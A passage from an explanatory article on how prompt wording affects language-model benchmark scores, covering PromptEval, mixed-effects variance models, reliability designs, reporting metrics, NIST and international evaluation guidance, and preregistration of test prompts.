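PromptEval, which Polo and colleagues introduced in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024), avoids most of these calls by predicting their results. The tester sends a random selection of the 10,000 combinations, perhaps 1,000 of them, and fits a simple formula to the answers:

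log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

Here *p* is the chance of a right answer, *a* describes how well the model does with the wording, and *d* is the difficulty of the item. If a wording has *a* = 0.3 and an item has *d* = −1.1, then *a* − *d* is 1.4, which corresponds to an 80% chance. The fitted values give a prediction for each of the 9,000 combinations that the tester didn't send. The tester then combines the real answers with the predictions to score every wording, and sorts the 20 scores to see the median, the worst and the scores in between.

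The method needs fewer calls because it combines information across wordings. With 1,000 calls, each wording has only 50 real answers, and one wording may score badly because it happened to get hard items. The formula can correct for this by using answers from the other wordings to estimate which items are hard. On MMLU, Polo and colleagues could estimate the distribution of scores over 100 templates with about as many calls as two ordinary runs of the benchmark.

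In its simplest form, the formula assumes that a good wording helps with every question. The experiment with "Please" and "I order you" contradicts this for individual questions. PromptEval can still estimate a wording's overall score, but it is poor at finding the questions that a model gets right in every wording.

Lior and colleagues also object that PromptEval requires answers that are either right or wrong, which limits its use for longer texts. Their method works with any numerical score, but it requires running all the prompts that PromptEval would have skipped.

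### Separating the sources of variation

A mixed-effects model estimates how much of the variation in a set of results comes from each source. For answers that are right or wrong, a version with wording as one of the sources looks like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + αₘ + bᵢ + wⱼ + cₘⱼ + dₘᵢ

Following generalizability theory, the formula splits a score into the overall average (μ), the ability of model *m* (αₘ), the effects of item *i* (bᵢ) and wording *j* (wⱼ), and the model's interactions with the wording (cₘⱼ) and the item (dₘᵢ). All the terms after αₘ are random effects, so the formula treats the 20 wordings as a sample from a larger set and estimates how much the effects of wordings in that set vary, instead of only scoring these 20.

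The analysis starts with a table listing the model, the item, the wording and whether the answer was right for each response. Software then finds the abilities and variances that make these answers most probable. Suppose model A's estimated ability exceeds model B's by 0.1, and cₘⱼ has an estimated standard deviation of 0.15. The effect wⱼ cancels out, and the difference between the two models' interactions has a standard deviation of 0.21. A new wording would therefore reverse the order of A and B about 32% of the time, which is more informative to report than that A is ahead.

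The logarithm on the left keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1 and makes the predicted effect of wording smaller, in percentage points, on very easy items. A wording that lowers the right-hand side by 0.15 reduces a 50% chance of success to 46%, but a 98% chance only to 97.7%. Subtracting the same number of percentage points from every item would exaggerate the harm on easy ones.

The American standards agency NIST recommends statistical models of this type in its publication AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report analyses 22 AI models on three benchmarks and distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. Two AI models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized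 accuracy, which is Clark's point.

The model in AI 800-3 doesn't appear to account for wording separately. NIST's *New Report*, which announced it, describes only two parts, variation between questions and inconsistency on the same question. That split is still useful. On two sets of reasoning tasks, the tested models averaged about 83%, but they answered each question about tables more consistently than each question about formal logic. If every question has only one wording, the effect of that wording is mixed into the question's apparent difficulty or the model's apparent ability. Adding wⱼ and cₘⱼ to the formula can't separate it unless the tester has collected answers to several wordings.

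### Choosing prompts, models and runs

Once a pilot study has produced the variances, a tester can calculate how reliable other designs would be before paying for them. Kishore demonstrates this with his simulated judge models, which rate learners' requests. Each design below multiplies the number of prompts by the number of judges and the number of runs:

| Prompts | Judges | Runs | Calls per text | Reliability for ranking | Reliability for levels |
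|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Repeating a prompt is the least effective use of the budget. Five runs of one prompt raise the reliability for ranking by 0.04, while four calls spread over two prompts and two judges raise it by 0.14. In these data, changing the judge alters the texts' relative scores more than changing the prompt does, so a single judge with an unlimited number of prompts would still reach a reliability of only 0.88, the same as two prompts and two judges. Kishore chose the variances, and with real data the prompts might matter more than the judges. The same few lines of code can do this calculation for any pilot study.

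If the tester treats the three judges as fixed, the reliability of the design with 12 calls rises from 0.93 to 0.98, but the scores then reflect only how these three judges rate the texts.

The pilot study needs enough prompts to estimate the variance between them. With four prompts, Kishore estimated how much prompts differ in severity at 0.053, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.996, so wide that the estimate is nearly useless for planning. He recommends using six to ten paraphrases and having two experts confirm beforehand that they are equivalent. He also warns against relying on a low temperature, which makes repeated runs agree more closely but doesn't affect the differences between prompts.

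### What to report

Tests in several wordings produce more numbers than a leaderboard has room for, and the choice between them can decide which model wins. Here are three invented models that answered the same 100 questions in four wordings:

| | Published wording | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Mean | Right in all four | Right in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 86 | 74 | 78 | 78 | 79 | 70 | 88 |
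| Model D | 82 | 83 | 80 | 83 | 82 | 60 | 97 |
| Model E | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 66 | 90 |

Model C scores highest on the published wording, D on the mean and E on the worst wording. E gets the same score in every wording but fails on different questions each time, so it answers only 66 questions correctly in every wording. C answers 70 correctly in every wording, although its scores vary the most. E is the best choice for a company whose customers all write in the same unknown style, because its worst score is the highest. If many customers ask the same question in different ways and all need the right answer, C is the best of the three.

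The share of questions that a model gets right in every wording falls as the tester adds wordings, so it means little without their number. Faghih and colleagues solve this by reporting the chance of success in *k* random wordings. If the model got a question right in *c* of the *m* wordings in the test, the chance that *k* of them, drawn at random, are all right is

(number of ways to choose k from c) / (number of ways to choose k from m)

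If a model answers a question correctly in nine of ten wordings, the chance that five wordings drawn at random from the ten all get correct answers is 126/252, or 50%. The tester averages this chance over all questions. A tester with ten wordings and another with seven can then both report a figure for five, and the two figures are comparable as long as the wordings are of a similar kind.

Ordinary accuracy doesn't predict the share of questions a model gets right in every wording well enough to separate models that are close in accuracy. Faghih and colleagues examined 164 pairs of models whose accuracies were within three points of each other, and in 40 pairs the more accurate model had the lower share. A company that tests reliability by repeating one prompt will also tend to overestimate it. In a controlled test, five attempts were all correct 0.5 to 11.3 points less often when each used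 a different wording than when all five used the same one.

Results for single questions need similar care. The typical model succeeded on the published wording but failed on most wordings, or the reverse, for 15.3% of TruthfulQA questions and 11.3% of MMLU questions. Those questions will mislead anyone who studies a model's errors to find out what it doesn't know.

The most direct way to report how wording affects a comparison between models is to count how often the ranking reverses. In the invented table, C leads in one wording and comes last in the other three. Box plots of each model's scores, which Lior and colleagues recommend, can't show these reversals by themselves. Lior and colleagues treat overlapping boxes as a sign that a tester could pick a prompt to suit a preferred ranking, but the boxes may also overlap when a bad prompt lowers both models' scores by the same three points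 and the lead never changes. The tester should subtract one model's score from the other's within each wording and publish the spread of those differences.

A short table can report the mean score with an error bar that includes variation from the choice of wordings, the lowest score, the share of questions answered correctly in five wordings, and the share of wordings in which the leading model stays ahead. The prompts and the model's responses belong in a public file, along with the number of responses the scoring program couldn't read.

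### What official guidance says

NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, its guidelines for automated benchmark tests, on January 30, 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31 and describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. As of early December 2026, the responsible NIST centre's list of updates did not include a final version.

The NIST AI 800-2 draft covers prompt sensitivity in its advice on designing a test, and mentions sensitivity analyses, which are reruns with changed settings. It also warns that an analysis may not account for prompt format, although such factors "may introduce random or systematic variations". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes that warning and argues that it is not enough. The Princeton researchers had tested 14 models as agents in more than 500 benchmark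 runs. The agents often coped well with real technical failures, such as a service that didn't respond, yet failed when the same instruction was reworded. The comment recommends that testers vary the prompt systematically, run each task several times, and publish the change in performance and the worst outcomes along with the average.

NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which the National Fair Housing Alliance sent with other civil society organisations, concentrates on discrimination and proposes testing whether a model treats people differently when only their race or another protected characteristic changes. This matched-pair design works only if the two prompts have the same tone. In the alliance's own test of housing recommendations, people who read the raw data found faults in the prompt template that automated scoring had missed.

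The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, published its first guidance in July 2026. The network's members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's *Best Practice* says that testers should score every model the same way but need not give every model the same prompts. If the aim is to find out what a model can do, a prompt that doesn't suit it reveals little. Testers may therefore improve the prompt for each model, as long as they record every version, the reason for each change and its effect on the results.

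They must also do this on separate data. The guidance suggests using two to five items for first experiments, 70% to 80% of the items for improving the prompt, and 20% to 30% for the final score. This prevents a prompt from being chosen because it happened to do well on the final items, but it makes the final score less precise. With 500 items, about 125 would remain for the final score, and the standard error at 80% accuracy would double from 1.8 to 3.6 percentage points. The guidance allows a smaller share for tuning when the set is large.

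It recommends several attempts at each item, error bars, and worst-case statistics for judging risks. It doesn't recommend testing several equally good wordings and reporting the spread in scores. It also doesn't cover agents, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, or tests of how a model tends to behave, which excludes many safety tests.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, tells evaluators in its *Issue Brief* to account for prompt sensitivity in safety tests, because small differences in wording can produce large differences in scores. Its example compares a question about making an explosive device with one about making homemade fireworks. These are arguably different requests, and a model could reasonably refuse the first and give safety advice for the second. A cleaner test would ask about the explosive device twice, once politely and once curtly.

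These practices matter most in system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that calling a model safer than its predecessor means that it scored better on a set of tests that someone built. The claim therefore covers only the wordings in those tests. If a card that gives a refusal rate also stated how many wordings each request had, where they came from and the rate for the worst one, readers would be able to judge how much the claim covers. Without this information, the rate may be accurate, but readers can't tell what set of prompts it describes.

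### Cost and the choice of wordings

Testing 20 wordings costs little for short questions but a lot for long tasks. Suppose one run of an agent costs 20 dollars. Running 50 tasks in 20 wordings then costs 20,000 dollars per model, or 100,000 dollars with five runs of each. Few testers will pay this for every new model. They can still give each task one randomly chosen wording, which costs 1,000 dollars for one run per task. They can also run a handful of tasks in many wordings to see whether the results change, though with so few tasks they would detect only large effects.

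Testers have to choose which wordings to include, even with a large budget. ReliableEval treats all acceptable prompts as equally likely, which simplifies the mathematics but is rarely true of users. Kishore points out that near-identical paraphrases can hide the effect of wording, while paraphrases that change the task can exaggerate it. Testers can reduce disagreement over their choice by publishing each wording with its score, so that readers who expect different users can calculate their own average.

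Freedom to choose the prompt is a more serious problem when the tester wants a particular result. Suppose two models are equally good on average, and each wording typically shifts each model's score by 2 points, independently of the other. Someone who tries 20 wordings and publishes the most favourable one can expect to show a lead of about five points. The published scores would be accurate, and a reader who saw only that wording would have no reason for suspicion. Choosing how to summarise the results adds more freedom, since the supporters of models C, D and E could each pick a summary that favours their model.

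Researchers in medicine and psychology limit this freedom with preregistration, committing to a plan before they collect data. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers preregistration best practice for AI tests too, and includes in it the approval of a draft report before the tester gets access to the model. For wording, the plan should contain the prompts or the exact rule for generating them, the number of runs, the scoring method and the figure that will decide the comparison. It should also say how to handle faulty prompts, because testers may otherwise label prompts faulty when they dislike the results.

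Before a test, the tester can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the prompt file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single letter. Publishing the prompts themselves would let a developer train a model on them. The tester can release the file after the test so that readers can confirm the prompts have not changed.

A fingerprint can't show what happened before registration. A developer could privately test its model on 100 wordings, register the 20 that gave the best scores, and then follow the plan exactly. The prompts should therefore come from somebody else, ideally an outside evaluator who draws them at random from a large pool after the developer has handed over the final model. The developer can still argue that the pool is unfair to its model, but it must do so before anyone knows the scores.
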